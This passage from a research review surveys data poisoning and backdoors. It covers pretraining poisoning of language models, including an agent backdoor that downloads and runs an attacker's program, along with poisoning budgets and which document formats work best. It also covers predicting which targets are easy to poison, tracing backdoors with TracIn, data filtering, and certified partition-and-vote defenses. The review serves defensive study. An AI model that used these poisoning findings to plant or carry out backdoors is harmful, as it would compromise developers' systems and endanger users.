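Producing gibberish and switching language are easy behaviours to learn, and the pretraining experiments mostly measured them before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. In a separate test, training on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the rate at which GPT-3.5-turbo switched to German to below 30%, and similar training nearly removed the behaviour from Pythia. Those examples countered the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor might not include any like them.

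Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour through a full training pipeline. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads, and the other was ordinary text that can appear in the user's own file paths.

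| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure favors the attacker, since a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce 92.7% if every prompt were equally vulnerable. The later training did little to remove the backdoor. For ordinary text and the largest model, the rate was 92.0% after the first of the three stages of later training and 92.7% after the last.

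Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

The 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250, and smaller numbers did much worse. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 20.0% of prompts with 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. Each setting had only one training run, so the last two rates are too close to rank. Even 2,500 documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues used, had very little effect here, so their figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour and not to language models in general. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so their results can't show whether success at this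 harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

The content of the documents mattered as much as their number. With the same budget, the 92.7% fell to 3.2% when the poisoned documents imitated conversations instead of stating the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. An evaluator who tested only the imitated conversations would have concluded that the model was nearly safe.

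Getting 0.1% of a training set past the filters is hard, though perhaps not impossible. Graf and colleagues' upper estimate for planted web comments was 0.13% of pages, but Hu and colleagues count tokens, and comments are short, so their share of tokens would be smaller. Getting a few hundred documents past the filters is much easier.

### Predicting which targets are easy to poison

Some attacks need no trigger. They make the trained model misclassify one input the attacker chose in advance, such as a photograph. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements on a clean model can predict which inputs are vulnerable. The attacker can alter 1% of the training images, too slightly for people to notice, but cannot change their labels. The attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training method.

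Some targets were much easier to poison than others. In one test on 100 photographs of planes, an attack called gradient matching succeeded 78.94% of the time overall. It succeeded every time for 58.67% of the pairs of photograph and wrong class, but less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

Xu and colleagues propose four measures. None requires running an attack.

- *Ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for the input over the course of clean training. If fₘₙ is the model after pass n through the data in run m, then EPA = (1/MN) · (the number of the M × N models fₘₙ that give the correct label).
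- *Dominant prediction score* (DPS) is the share of those predictions that go to the most frequent label, whether or not it is correct, so it can be computed for inputs without a known label.
- *Poisoning distance* (δ) is the smallest step η for which a model with parameters w − ηg puts the input in the attacker's class. Here w are the clean parameters and g is the gradient of the loss for the input with the attacker's label.
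- *Budget lower bound* (τ) estimates the share of poisoned data needed to make training settle at the altered parameters w′ = w − δg. It is the larger of 0 and ⟨w′, ḡ⟩/B, where ḡ is the average gradient of the clean training data at w′. B is the most that poisoned data can pull in the other direction, and depends only on the number of classes.

EPA and DPS measure how firmly the model settles on a label. δ and τ also depend on the attacker's chosen class. δ comes closer to leverage because it measures how far the model has to move before the decision changes. Despite its name, τ doesn't certify a decision, because it applies to only one set of altered parameters and an attacker might reach another set that gives the same wrong answer with less poison.

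For the main test, the researchers computed EPA from 100 clean training runs of 40 passes each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. From each class, they took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They attacked each image toward each of the nine wrong classes, using eight retrained models each time, for a total of 72,000 attacks. In every class, attacks succeeded more often on the low-EPA images. For planes, the success rate was 93.83% on low-EPA images and 47.28% on high-EPA ones.

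Part of this difference may come from errors that the clean model already made. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations for this reason when they tested δ and τ, but they don't describe doing so for EPA. A second experiment, which trained only the last layer of an existing model, avoids most of this problem because it used only images that every clean model had classified correctly at the end of training. In that experiment, an attack called bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones.

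Comparing the two ends of the ranking exaggerates how well a measure works for the inputs in between. On 200 randomly chosen images from one class, the correlations with attack success were much weaker:

| Measure | Gradient matching | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | −0.144 | −0.511 |
| DPS | −0.095 | −0.390 |

The correlations are negative, as predicted, but EPA explains only 2% of the variation in success for gradient matching and 26% for bullseye polytope. With 200 images, the 95% confidence interval for −0.144 runs from about −0.28 to −0.01, and the interval for −0.095 includes zero. The relationship is probably weak for gradient matching partly because the attack succeeds on most targets at this budget, which leaves little variation to predict.

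Smaller budgets support this explanation. The next table gives success rates for photographs of dogs.

| Training images altered | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

The measure is nearly useless for this class at a poisoning budget of 1%, because the attacker can flip almost any target, but it separates the targets well at 0.1%. An operator who wants to know which inputs to protect should therefore test a predictor at a realistic attacker's budget.

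The measures that depend on the attacker's class also did fairly well. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong class that was easiest to produce with the hardest. Both δ and τ were lower for the easier class in eight cases out of ten. A result at least that good would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and the values for individual images varied much more than the averages differed. Among images with similar EPA, δ and τ separated easy from hard attacks better than EPA did.

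The model's final confidence takes only one training run to measure, but it failed to predict attack success. In attacks meant to make the model classify planes as birds, high-EPA images had an average confidence of 0.9985 and a success rate of 47%, while a group with lower EPA had an average confidence of 0.9999 and a success rate of 91%. The second group included only images with high confidence, so the comparison doesn't measure the correlation across all images, but it does show that an attacker can easily change some classifications made with very high confidence.

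EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The rows give success rates for two attacks and two target classes.

| Attack and target class | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, class 1 | 66% | 84% | 25% |
| Gradient matching, class 2 | 78% | 94% | 53% |
| Bullseye polytope, class 1 | 72% | 63% | 34% |
| Bullseye polytope, class 2 | 59% | 69% | 75% |

In three of the four rows, the images that EPA predicted would be easiest to poison were the hardest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since 500 images per class are too few for the model to learn stable predictions. Two other features of the experiment may have contributed: they computed EPA from only eight training runs, and the attacker could alter only 0.05% of the images. Whatever the cause, an operator with a new dataset can't assume that EPA correctly ranks how easy its inputs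 are to poison.

All four measures need a model trained on clean data, which a developer who collects text or images from the web may not have. They also don't apply to backdoors, which Xu and colleagues left out because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the trigger rather than on the input under attack.

### Tracing a backdoor to its training examples

Data attribution can identify the examples that planted a backdoor, provided the investigator has seen the backdoor work. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. Of these, 500 paired a trigger in a particular context with a wrong answer. Another 500 paired the trigger in a harmless context with the right answer, so searching for the trigger alone would not separate the two groups. The fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer to 80.9% of the questions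 meant to activate the backdoor and answered about 94% of ordinary questions correctly.

The most successful method was TracIn, which follows the steps of training. A training step on example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so it changes a quantity B by about −η∇B · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these changes over versions of the model saved during training:

- score of z for B = −(the sum of ηₜ ∇B(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ) over the saved versions θₜ)

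The investigator has to choose B, which means choosing a question and an answer. Li and colleagues tried four combinations, using the logit of the answer as B. They used average precision to measure how well the scores ranked the poisoned examples above the others. Average precision is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one.

| Question and answer | TracIn | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
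| Trigger, attacker's answer | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Trigger, right answer | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| No trigger, attacker's answer | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| No trigger, right answer | 0.17 | 0.08 |

TracIn worked well only when the question contained the trigger and the answer was the harmful one. The last column shows results for a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the question and each training example. This method ignores the answer, so the investigator's choice of answer doesn't matter, but it wrongly picked the harmless examples with the trigger about twice as often as chance would.

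The results also depended on the attribution method and the model. Three methods other than TracIn scored at most 0.22, even with the trigger and the attacker's answer. TracIn fell to 0.48 when B was the loss on the full response instead of the answer's logit, because the explanation around the answer diluted the signal. The same version of TracIn scored 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned a weaker backdoor.

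To check that the selected examples had caused the behaviour, the researchers removed the 500 with the highest TracIn scores and retrained the model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost the same as the 5.0% after removing all 500 poisoned examples. The removed examples included only 84% of the poisoned ones, so about 80 remained in the training data. A defender can therefore stop a backdoor without finding every poisoned example, as long as too few remain to create it.

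### When nobody knows the trigger

Before an attack, the investigator has only ordinary questions and right answers, the combination in the last row of the table. That combination scored 0.17, but the score varied so much between training runs that the resulting ranking is not reliably better than a random one. Rescaled influence functions would estimate the size of an example's effect more accurately, but they also need a question to measure the effect on.

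The problem resembles system O's hidden response to "official correction", which no passage in the original set could reveal. The difference is that TracIn uses the model's parameters as well as its outputs, and planting a backdoor changes the parameters. The third row shows some effect of this change, since the attacker's wrong answer without the trigger gave a score of 0.31, about three times that of a random ranking. An investigator could try each wrong option of a multiple-choice question, but few other tasks have such a short list of possible answers, and an agent's harmful action could be almost any command.

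A defender can instead search the training data for traces of poisoning. A small poisoned set can only change a model if many of its examples teach the same thing, so it tends to contain repeated phrases or unusual matches between pictures and captions. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks image–text pairs on six such features before training, and doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or how much of the data is poisoned. Across 19 attack settings, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of those settings, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data. The filter failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed data from collections that contained no poison.

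These error rates would be harder to accept for a large text collection. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, a filter with the same rates would discard 5.4 million clean documents to catch 246 poisoned ones. A phrase that occurs 250 times among so many documents may also be hard to tell apart from ordinary repetition.

Developers can still estimate the budget for a kind of backdoor without knowing a real attacker's trigger. They can plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the training data, vary the number of documents that contain it, and measure how often the trigger works after training. The results give a lower bound on the leverage curve for that behaviour. They don't show whether someone has already planted another trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checks that don't depend on the trigger, such as running commands in an isolated environment and asking a person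 to confirm risky ones.

### Training by partition and vote

A certificate can cover unknown triggers because it limits the effect of any planted example, whatever it contains. Levine and Feizi train classifiers on separate parts of the data and have them vote, so a trigger can change only the votes of classifiers trained on a poisoned example.

The difficulty is keeping the classifiers accurate. In their 2020 experiments, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions in the training data on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a classifier can learn from few examples. On CIFAR-10 they could certify half against only nine, using 50 classifiers that together labeled about 70% of the images correctly. Even the smallest attack on the models that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 altered 50 images. Levine and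 Feizi would count each altered image as a deletion and an insertion, making 100 changes, far more than nine.

Using more classifiers doesn't necessarily raise the certified budget. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 7 for the right answer over the runner-up. The margin is 28, so the answer can withstand any 13 insertions. With 250 classifiers, each learns from a fifth as much data and makes more mistakes. If they vote 100 to 80, the margin is 20 and the answer can withstand any nine insertions. *Run-Off Election* improves on the plain vote by adding a second round between the two leading answers, so that classifiers that first voted for other answers also affect the result. It reports gains of a few percentage points in the share of images that can be certified.

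Simple backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, which makes it possible to estimate how much this protection would weaken a language model. To certify one decision against 250 inserted documents, a unanimous vote needs at least 501 models, because 500 would allow a tie. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and splitting them 501 ways leaves about 519 million for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, and 501 models of that size would rarely all agree on a difficult question. The certificate would also have to hold for every token of a long answer.

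Each model can be larger as training sets grow, because the number of parts can stay the same. With 2.6 trillion tokens, each of the 501 models could have about 260 million parameters. A developer who assumed that attackers poison a fixed fraction of the data would not get this benefit, since the number of documents to guard against would grow with the data. But 501 models protect only against attacks that use up to 250 poisoned documents. Certifying an agent against the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used would take more than a million models, each trained on about 100,000 tokens.
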